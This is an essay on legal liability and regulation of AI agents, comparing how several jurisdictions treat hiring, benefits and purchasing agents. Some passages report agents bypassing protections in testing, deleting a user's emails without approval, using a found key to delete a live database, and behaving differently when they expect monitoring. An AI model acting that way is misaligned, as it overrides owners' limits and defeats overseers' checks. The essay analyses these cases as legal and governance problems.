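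Article 8 is optional because some drafters thought existing rules on mistake were enough. A Singapore case shows how those rules work when both sides use software. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, because the relevant knowledge was that of B2C2's programmer, who did not know of any mistake when he wrote the program.

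That method suits a program that carries out fixed instructions, but an agent built on a language model may make an offer that no programmer wrote or thought about. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and decided to leave the matter to judges. Article 8 makes their work somewhat easier by letting them ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known.

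Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. The drafters regarded such programs as tools, but foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt. Under the Act, a customer who makes a typing error while dealing with a company's program can sometimes cancel the result. The company has no similar right under the Act when its own program errs, so it would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps a party whose error the other side could not have noticed.

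Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle these questions in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The Institute had not yet approved their May version. Two manufacturers might agree, for example, that no order above €50,000 is binding until a person confirms it. A shop could put a similar limit in its consumer terms, but it would be wiser to show it in the chat, where customers will see it.

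### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought his tickets, and the airline refused his claim.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another.

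The ruling binds no other court, and people often read it too broadly. Moffatt won because of negligent misrepresentation, which means the airline carelessly gave him wrong information and he spent money relying on it. The laptop customer bought her laptop months before the agent wrote to her, so her better claim is in contract, since she gave up the laptop in return for the promise of €900.

Suppose instead that the agent had promised her a €100 voucher and asked for nothing in return. Courts in England and Canada do not normally enforce a promise of a gift, so the shop might owe her nothing, even though the agent's promise plainly counts as the shop's.

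### Regulators and the autonomy excuse

The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system to pick out suspicious childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had not unlawfully discriminated, because no human had decided to discriminate and the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

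The Dutch case was easy in one respect, because people had put applicants' nationality into the scoring system. If an agent had inferred nationality from applicants' names on its own, the excuse would have been more plausible on the facts, but it should still have failed in law. Article 5 of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for lawful processing and requires it to prove compliance. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing an agent is a decision about how to process data, so the controller cannot separate the agent's acts from its own choice.

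The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took the same position on 8 October 2026, when Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had already written that agents are not legal entities and that organizations might try to blame them for errors.

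The October statement followed reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems during testing. The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, but Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that the ICO had found nobody in breach. He adds that it admitted some current training practices are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and that it was raising this with the government.

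The ICO has not fully settled who is responsible. In *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, Rijo (2026) reports that its call for evidence asked who counts as the controller when an agent processes data, and that the answers will feed into a statutory code. The shop's responsibility is clear. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) advises ordinary businesses that they are responsible and, for the most part, the company that built the tool is not. Responsibility is less clear when a supplier uses the shop's conversations to improve its own product.

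On 30 October the ICO joined the competition, financial and communications regulators in a statement on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. Loosemore's summary in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) is that the law still applies, especially to companies that offer agents to consumers. He adds that the UK government has no comparable position on agents that deal with public services for citizens.

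Personal agents make attribution matter to customers too. Suppose the laptop customer's own agent had falsely told the shop that the screen was broken. Under the Model Law's approach, that statement would count as hers. Her remedy would be against the company that supplied her agent, which may explain why regulators are concentrating on suppliers. In mid-November the DRCF (2026) told ministers what it expects of firms that launch such agents. When Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK a week later, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply as to any other product.

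The CMA had already published guidance for businesses that use agents. According to Reed Smith, the CMA expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including how it handles refunds, and to correct any problems promptly. A shop that paid the €900 but left the agent unchanged could therefore still face action from the CMA.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has likewise refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

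### The knowledge-and-control objection

Regulators agree that the organization using an agent answers for it. Reed and colleagues doubt that this can work if the responsibility rests on that organization alone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Regulators hold a firm responsible on the assumption that it can foresee the risks of its activity and control them.
2. An agent makes risks harder to foresee, because its actions are unpredictable and it cannot reliably explain them.
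3. An agent makes risks harder to control, because it acts without approval and may learn to get around monitoring.
4. Much of the missing knowledge lies with other companies. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how a shop will use it, and the shop knows how it uses the agent but not how the model fails.
5. Rules aimed only at the user therefore make it liable for risks that it cannot understand or control, and they do little to reduce those risks.

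Reed and colleagues still want the user to bear primary responsibility, but they also want regulators to have authority over suppliers. Microsoft funded the research, though the recommendations would mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.

Many duties, however, do not depend on foresight. The shop owes the refund because of what it promised, whether or not anyone could have predicted the message. A strict duty is also fair, because the shop chose the agent, saves money by using it and can plan for its errors, while the customer can do none of these. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refund requests a month and wrongly agrees to one in 200, at an average of €60 each. The errors cost the shop €600 a month, which it can compare with the wages it saves.

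Reed and colleagues respond that duties that look strict are softer in practice. Regulators publish guidance and go easier on firms that followed it, so the real standard is closer to careful management. This is a fair description of fines but not of the customer's claim, because a shop that followed all the guidance may avoid a penalty but must still pay her the €900.

The claim that agents make risks unforeseeable is also narrower than it seems. The shop cannot foresee that its agent will offer a particular refund to a particular customer, but it can easily foresee that the agent will sometimes grant refunds it should not. Reed and colleagues accept that users may still foresee general categories of risk, and knowing the category is enough to take most precautions.

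A third reply is that an organization does not have to predict an agent's steps if it limits what the agent can do. Reed and colleagues themselves conclude that reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough without technical restrictions. A written instruction is a weak restriction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles reports that the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory, and it began deleting emails. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions.

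Access limits fail when organizations set them carelessly. Brinsa describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, ran into a login problem during test work. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume holding the live database. The agent chose to use the key, but the company had left such a powerful key where the agent could read it.

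The shop could set its payment system to reject any refund on a purchase older than 30 days unless a manager enters a code. The agent could still promise a refund, though, and that promise would bind the shop. Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer, even though the chatbot paid nothing. The shop would therefore also have to control what the agent says, for example by sending every refund offer from a fixed template that only the payment system can trigger. A second program could hold back any other message that mentions a refund. Even so, a customer might read "we'll sort this out for you" as a promise.

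The objection is strongest when the fault lies inside the model. Suppose the agent grants refunds more readily to people who write fluently, which disadvantages recent immigrants. The shop can discover this by sending the agent pairs of messages that differ only in their grammar, but it cannot retrain the model, and a small shop has no influence over the developer. Making the shop liable gives it a useful reason to switch off the agent or change supplier, but the developer's other customers still have the same fault. This is a reason to add duties for suppliers, not to reduce the shop's.

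### Blame inside the organization

An organization that answers to outsiders for an agent's actions still decides whom to hold responsible internally. Managers are often advised to name one person as the owner of each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this can shift blame to the nearest employee, who approved a system she did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. The shop's manager could be in this position if head office bought the agent and she receives only its weekly report.

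UK financial regulation offers a better model, because it places personal duties on senior managers, who can decide whether the firm uses an agent at all. The same article describes a Harvard proposal to classify agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever really controls them. Under the traditional English rules, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did however careful he had been, while a dog's owner was liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous. By analogy, a company that gave an agent wide access to its systems would be liable regardless of its precautions. The difficulty is that one extra permission can move an agent from the dog category to the wolf category.

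### What suppliers answer for

A software supplier may legally be the employer's agent, even though the software itself is not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in federal court in California.

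US discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley v. Workday proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Employers traditionally do that work themselves, so they had arguably delegated it to Workday. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

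Under Lin's reasoning, the more a product decides by itself, the more its supplier resembles a delegate. Suppliers of AI agents are therefore more exposed to liability than suppliers of simple filters, which gives them a reason to describe their products as assistants that employers configure. The theory applies only to discrimination statutes that mention agents, so it would not help the laptop customer, who already has a good claim against the shop.

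The shop will want to recover its losses from the supplier, and the Model Law does not affect any such claim. Their contract usually decides the outcome. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to one year's fees. Under such a limit, if the shop pays €200 a month and the agent promises €30,000 in unauthorised refunds over a weekend, the shop could recover at most €2,400.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded in September that large developers have far too much freedom to pass on liability in this way. The organizations that end up liable often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

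Financial regulation offers one way to do this without regulating suppliers directly. When a firm outsources work, the UK's financial regulator requires the firm to get certain promises from the supplier, such as access for auditors and warning of serious problems. Reed and colleagues report that this requirement led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The approach works because banks are valuable customers who all need the same clauses. Small shops would need a similar rule, since a supplier has little reason to negotiate with each of them.

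The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer directly liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it will not compensate a shop for unwanted refunds or an applicant for a discriminatory rejection.

### Senator Warner's registry

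In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. It would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own.

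Warner's draft concerns agents that do things for consumers, such as booking trips or shopping. Under this duty, a shopping agent should not steer its user to a more expensive laptop to earn its supplier a commission from the seller. Software cannot owe or breach a duty, so the supplier would have to answer for the failure.

A fiduciary duty is owed to the person the agent serves, so it would protect the laptop customer against her own agent but not against the shop's. If the shop's agent had such a duty too, it would owe loyalty to the shop, and giving a generous refund would breach that duty. Job applicants and benefit claimants are in the same position, because the agents that decide about them work for someone else. A registry could help them more if it also covered those agents, because applicants and claimants could then find out which company supplied the agent that turned them down.

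## Three agents tested against each regime

An employer in Manchester may let Agent A reject job applicants if the employer tells them about the decision and has a person reconsider it on request. The same practice is probably illegal in Munich. Agent B may suspend benefits in Munich only if a statute authorizes it, and in many American cases only after a hearing. Agent C may sign purchase contracts in all of these places.

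*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that research on governing agents lists the legal constraints in regulated settings but does not specify which designs remain lawful under them. The table shows whether the three agents, as their organizations now run them, are lawful under each regime. It includes duties that start in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. It also includes the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as Agents A and B, which start on 2 December 2027.

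| Regime | Agent A (hiring) | Agent B (benefits) | Agent C (purchasing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies. A recruiter must assess each rejection, so the agent may not reject alone | Applies. The agent may suspend payments alone only if a statute allows it | Does not apply to a choice between companies. May act alone |
| EU AI Act | Applies. The employer must oversee and monitor the agent, which may act alone | Applies. The office must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. May act alone | People who deal with the agent must know it is an AI. May act alone |
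| UK GDPR | Applies. May act alone with notice and review on request, if sensitive data play no part | Same as for Agent A, unless a statute permits the use of sensitive data | Does not apply to a choice between companies. May act alone |
| China | Applies. May act alone until an applicant refuses the decision | Applies. May act alone until a claimant refuses the decision | No binding rule on the decision, but someone may have to file the agent. May act alone |
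| Colorado | Applies. May act alone with notice, a letter and sometimes a review | Unclear whether the statute covers a public office | Does not apply. May act alone |
| California | Applies to larger businesses. May act alone with notice and an explanation on request | Does not apply to public bodies | Does not apply to a choice between companies. May act alone |
| US government rules | Do not apply to a private employer | Apply. Often a hearing or human review must come first | Do not apply to a private buyer |
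| Canada's Directive | Does not apply to a private employer | Applies in federal departments. May act alone only at levels I and II | Does not apply to a private buyer |

Leaving sensitive data aside, the rules in three rows of the table can stop Agent B from acting alone, those in one row can stop Agent A, and none can stop Agent C. Outside the EU, Agent A's employer mostly has to give applicants information and, in some places, a review of the decision. Agent C's manufacturer owes its suppliers little beyond what contract law requires.

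### The benefits agent

Agent B faces the tightest limits because it takes away money that the claimant already receives and cannot get elsewhere. The agent now suspends the payment and then sends the letter, but an American welfare office would have to hold a hearing before stopping the money, under *Goldberg v. Kelly*. A Canadian federal department would have to score the agent first, and good safeguards could determine whether an official must make the final decision. A German office would need a statute, and the one for benefits offices probably does not cover a serious mismatch in someone's income.

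Colorado does not fit this pattern. Its statute covers public benefits, "including eligibility and renewal determinations", but the duties fall on deployers, and a deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado". The statute does not specify whether a state benefits office counts as doing business. If the office does not, the software company also has no duty to give it documentation about Agent B, because developers owe that documentation only to deployers. A private contractor that runs the agent for the office would more clearly count as a deployer, but it could argue that comparing declared income with payroll records is fraud prevention, which the statute at least partly exempts.

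California's privacy rules clearly do not cover an agent that decides public benefits, which leaves claimants no better off. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give government entities as an example of "nonbusinesses", and public benefits are not on the list of significant decisions. Someone refused an instalment plan by a shop's agent can therefore have a right to an explanation of the software's logic, but someone who loses her benefits has no such right under these rules. She still has due process rights, which may protect her better, but she has to know that she needs them.

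The UK and China allow Agent B to stop a payment before dealing with the claimant. A UK claimant with rent due on Friday can contest the suspension only after the office has made its decision. Under China's Article 24, a claimant can refuse the decision, but the office has no deadline for making a new one.

The AI Act's timetable also favours the office. If a public authority already uses an agent when the high-risk duties start, the agent may have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. The agent with the most power over people's income could therefore be the last of the three to meet the Act's requirements.

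### The hiring agent

Agent A in the EU is an exception, because the employer needs more than notices and a review procedure. The recruiter approves fifty rejections with one click, so the decisions are very probably solely automated. An employer with a few hundred applications cannot easily show that automation is necessary, so it would have to have the recruiter assess each application. The AI Act adds duties to monitor the agent but does not require a person to make each decision.

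In California the employer may keep the one-click approval but must disclose it. The notice to applicants must state the software's specific purpose, and a phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is too vague. If a human takes part without meeting the agency's standard for involvement, the notice must also explain that person's role. Agent A's employer would have to tell applicants that a recruiter approves rejections in batches, based on one line about each person. Some employers may prefer to improve the review rather than disclose this.

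California's hiring exception, which frees the employer from offering an opt-out or an appeal, depends on a narrow definition of performance at work. The California Privacy Protection Agency's definition excludes interest in joining a union, interest in other jobs, a person's location off duty and, with small exceptions, the use of personal social media accounts. An agent that chooses its own steps could look up an applicant's posts without being told to. Unless the employer blocks such searches or reads the logs, it could lose the exception without knowing it.

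Colorado's statute affects the employer's contract with the software company as well as the employer's letters to applicants. In a lawsuit under the state's anti-discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the two according to each one's share in the violation. A contract clause that protects either of them from liability for its own discriminatory acts is void. This does not apply to a software company that met its documentation duties and whose product the employer used in a way the software company never intended.

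According to the employment law firm Littler, California's rules do not cover smaller organizations or employers with no applicants, employees or independent contractors in the state. The US government rules and Canada's Directive do not apply to private employers. If a US federal agency used Agent A, the White House memorandum would probably apply and require the agency to test the agent before using it.

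### The purchasing agent

The contracts Agent C signs bind its manufacturer. No regime in the table requires the manufacturer to set a spending limit or let a manager see the terms before the agent signs, though it would be wise to do both.

The main binding AI rule for Agent C in the EU is that its provider must design it so that the salespeople it emails know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Nannini and colleagues list the same transparency duty for agents that answer customers or write to sales prospects. For agents that process invoices, they list data protection law because these agents handle information about employees and vendors.

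China comes closest to regulating Agent C. Under its agent guidelines, the user should keep the final say over autonomous decisions, so the manager should be able to stop a purchase, but the guidelines are only policy. The filing rules could matter more. Chinese regulators are likely to treat a product that deals with suppliers as a service to the public, so the provider may have to file Agent C even though it affects no individual's rights. A bank's internal lending agent would remain unfiled.

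Self-employed suppliers are another exception. Suppose Agent C drops a self-employed machinist who earns most of her income from the manufacturer. She is a natural person, so the GDPR could cover the decision. California's rules cover "independent contracting opportunities", so a large manufacturer may owe her a notice if the work counts as hiring a contractor rather than buying goods. Colorado's employment category would not cover her, because she would not become an employee. A competitor who does the same work through a one-person company would probably have no such rights in any of these places.

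### Changing one fact at a time

If the benefits office added an official who approved Agent B's suspensions in batches of fifty with one click, very little would change. The German provisions on fully automated official decisions might stop applying, since an official would now take some part. But the GDPR and UK rules would still apply because the official would not meaningfully review the cases, and due process and Canada's Directive apply whether or not a decision is fully automated.

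If the official properly assesses every file, the GDPR's and the UK's rules on solely automated decisions stop applying, as does China's right to refuse. The same change for Agent A would also end California's duties, under what Ogletree Deakins calls the "human involvement" exception. Colorado's law, the AI Act, Canada's Directive and due process would still apply. Applicants in California who were still rejected after this review would lose their right to an explanation under these rules.

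Suppose Agent A asks a verification company's agent whether applicants hold the degrees they claim, and rejects everyone whose degree it cannot confirm. Using the outside agent does not exempt the employer from any regime. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the verification company's answer may also count as a decision under the GDPR. In California, when an applicant opts out after processing has begun, the employer must pass the request on to its service providers, which then have the same 15 business days to stop. Colorado is more lenient toward the verification company. If the employer built the company's component into its hiring system without the company's actual knowledge, the company is not a developer and has no documentation duties, even if its answer settled the outcome.

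Agent C already deals with other firms' agents, but this does not change its legal position. Each firm is responsible for the offers its own agent makes, with exceptions for obvious mistakes.

Suppose the employer builds Agent A itself and uses it only internally, so applicants never chat with it. The employer would no longer have filing duties in China or the EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Colorado's developer duties would not apply, since the statute excludes those who develop and use the technology only for internal purposes. But it would still owe applicants the duties the table lists for rejections, because an applicant suffers the same loss whether or not she chatted with the agent. The employer's duties under the AI Act would grow, because it would be both provider and deployer.

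The employer could avoid Colorado's rules by having Agent A only arrange each CV under standard headings for a recruiter, without scoring, ranking or recommending anyone. The statute excludes that use, but the employer would lose most of the time savings it hoped for.

### Rules on decisions and rules on systems

Min, who leads the South Korean branch of the privacy association IAPP, argued in November 2026 that privacy law will govern AI agents and that AI law will not. His argument has two parts, one about how the laws work and one about why they require human involvement:

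1. AI statutes mainly control a system when it enters the market.
2. An agent acts and adapts after that point, so a check at the start cannot properly capture what it does.
3. Privacy law applies each time an organization processes personal data, and so follows the agent as it works.
4. AI statutes require human oversight as a protection against error, which becomes a weaker reason as AI becomes more accurate than people.
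5. Privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination, which does not depend on accuracy.
6. Privacy law's rules on automated decisions will therefore govern agents more than statutes on AI systems will.

Premise 1 is overstated for the AI Act, which requires providers to monitor high-risk agents after sale and deployers to suspend them if they become dangerous. Premise 2 is stronger, because Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents seemed to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. A hiring agent that recognises a test could pass it and then treat real applicants worse.

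Min's account of privacy law as dynamic leaves a difficulty with Premise 3. An article in the National Law Review argues that the GDPR is static because it assumes that a person at the controller decides in advance which data to collect, how to use them and when to delete them. An agent doesn't fit this model because it generates its own intermediate steps. California's rules have the same weakness, since a business may not collect categories of personal information that its notice did not disclose, and an agent may find a new source on its own. This objection weakens the general rules on data more than the rules on decisions, because a rejection is still a decision whichever sources the agent used.

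Premise 4 fails for decisions that have no correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes scarce housing aid and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Accuracy is not a meaningful measure of such decisions, so improving it cannot make human oversight unnecessary. The example is also a problem for the AI Act, whose accuracy requirement assumes there is a standard for checking the agent's choices.

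The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about decisions than about privacy law, because Colorado's statute is part of the state's consumer protection law and due process is a constitutional guarantee. The rules also don't need to mention AI. The CPPA rejected a request to put the term back into its definition, because its rules apply to any technology that replaces human decision-making. In the table, every limit that can stop an agent from acting alone comes from a rule on decisions, although Canada's Directive sets its limit by scoring the whole system.

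#### Four objections

The number of decisions an agent can make is a serious problem for rules that rely on individuals. The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that giving individuals more power is not the way to protect privacy, especially with AI, because people will make bad choices even when companies stop manipulating them. A warehouse worker whose shifts an agent assigns every day could not examine each assignment. California's rules reflect this by letting a business answer a person's request with a summary if it used its software on them more than four times in a year. Staff approval does not scale well either. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* cites research that found occasional approvals poorly suited to agents that work continuously across a public body's departments.

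Min can correctly reply that the EU's ban legally applies whether or not anyone complains. But complaints prompted the two German fines for unexplained refusals, and regulators have rarely tested whether automation was necessary.

Min's argument mostly doesn't cover decisions made without personal data. If Agent C drops a small manufacturer, privacy law gives the company no right to contest the loss. But the AI Act does not treat purchasing as high-risk, so this objection shows only that legislators could write system rules that cover such agents, as China's filing rules may already do. It is not an argument for the existing system rules.

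Some harm occurs before any decision about a particular person. An employer's agent might show a warehouse job mostly to men, so that many women never apply. Colorado and California expressly exclude advertising from the decisions they regulate, but the AI Act lists software for placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use. Unequal rejection rates are a similar problem, because an applicant cannot see them from her own rejection letter. Rules on systems are clearly better at addressing both problems.

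Weak enforcement affects both kinds of rule. Colorado budgeted for less than half an employee for enforcement, although from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many organizations it gave time to correct violations. In California, businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers must publish how many access and opt-out requests they received and refused. They need not publish the number of appeals, although most businesses will probably offer appeals instead of opt-outs. Enforcement of the rules for systems is no stronger. Canadian departments had published fewer than twenty impact assessments by 2024, and under the EU's AI Act providers will check their own compliance for most high-risk uses.

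#### The case for rules on systems

Michigan's unemployment agency could have tested the income rule in its fraud software on a few hundred cases that staff had already settled, and found the fault before accusing anyone. The claimants' rights helped them only after they were accused.

Such tests are more necessary with an agent, because its supplier can replace the model without the office changing anything. Colorado's statute, which otherwise focuses on decisions, requires developers to tell deployers within a reasonable time about updates likely to materially affect the software's output. A lender with this notice can rerun old applications through the new version before it refuses anyone. Individual rights don't provide this early check, because they apply only after the agent has refused someone.

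Rules on the underlying models are a poor substitute for rules on automated decisions. The EU's voluntary code for the most powerful models, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could pass all four assessments and still reject qualified applicants.

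Min is therefore right about what an organization may let its agent do today. Rules on decisions determine whether Agent A may reject someone and whether Agent B may stop a payment, and in the EU few other rules will do so for another year. But he is wrong if governing an agent also includes finding its faults before it harms thousands of people, because that requires testing the system, and no individual right makes an organization do so.

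### What each control costs and prevents

The costs in the table come from the examples and cases in earlier sections. They are rough, but the differences between them are large.

| Control | Cost to the organization | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper human review of every refusal | Thirteen employees for 600 files a day | Errors that a careful reader can see in one file | Bias that reviewers share or accept from the software |
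| Notice, reasons and review on request | A letter for each refusal, and staff time for each challenge | Errors that the person notices and contests | People who never learn of the decision or do not respond |
| Filing with a regulator | A form, a self-assessment and updates | Public services that the regulator does not know about | Agents that an organization builds for its own staff |
| Testing and monitoring | Stored cases, logs and regular reruns | Faults and drift that affect many people | Single errors, and anything nobody thought to test |
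| Liability for the agent's promises | €600 a month in the online shop example | Losses to customers who relied on a promise | Rejected applicants and others with no contract |

Reviewing every refusal is by far the most expensive control, and the evidence that it works is mixed. In Michigan, the agency made far fewer wrong accusations of fraud when staff were involved, but it still reversed many of the findings they had taken part in. In experiments, reviewers also followed biased recommendations.

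Testing a sample costs much less. One employee who thoroughly checks a small random sample of files each day would probably find a fault affecting 2 percent of files within a week. Her checks would not help people outside the sample, so the organization still needs a way for them to object. A few employees could handle both tasks at a bank if only a small share of applicants ask for a review. But under the EU's ban, the bank would still need an exception for the refusals that nobody reviewed.

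The easiest improvement to Agent B would be for the office to send the letter and wait for an answer before suspending the payment. The office would pay some claimants who really had hidden income and have to recover the money later. But a waitress who worked in January and then lost her job could explain this before missing her rent, and the office could correct the rule before applying it to the next claimant.
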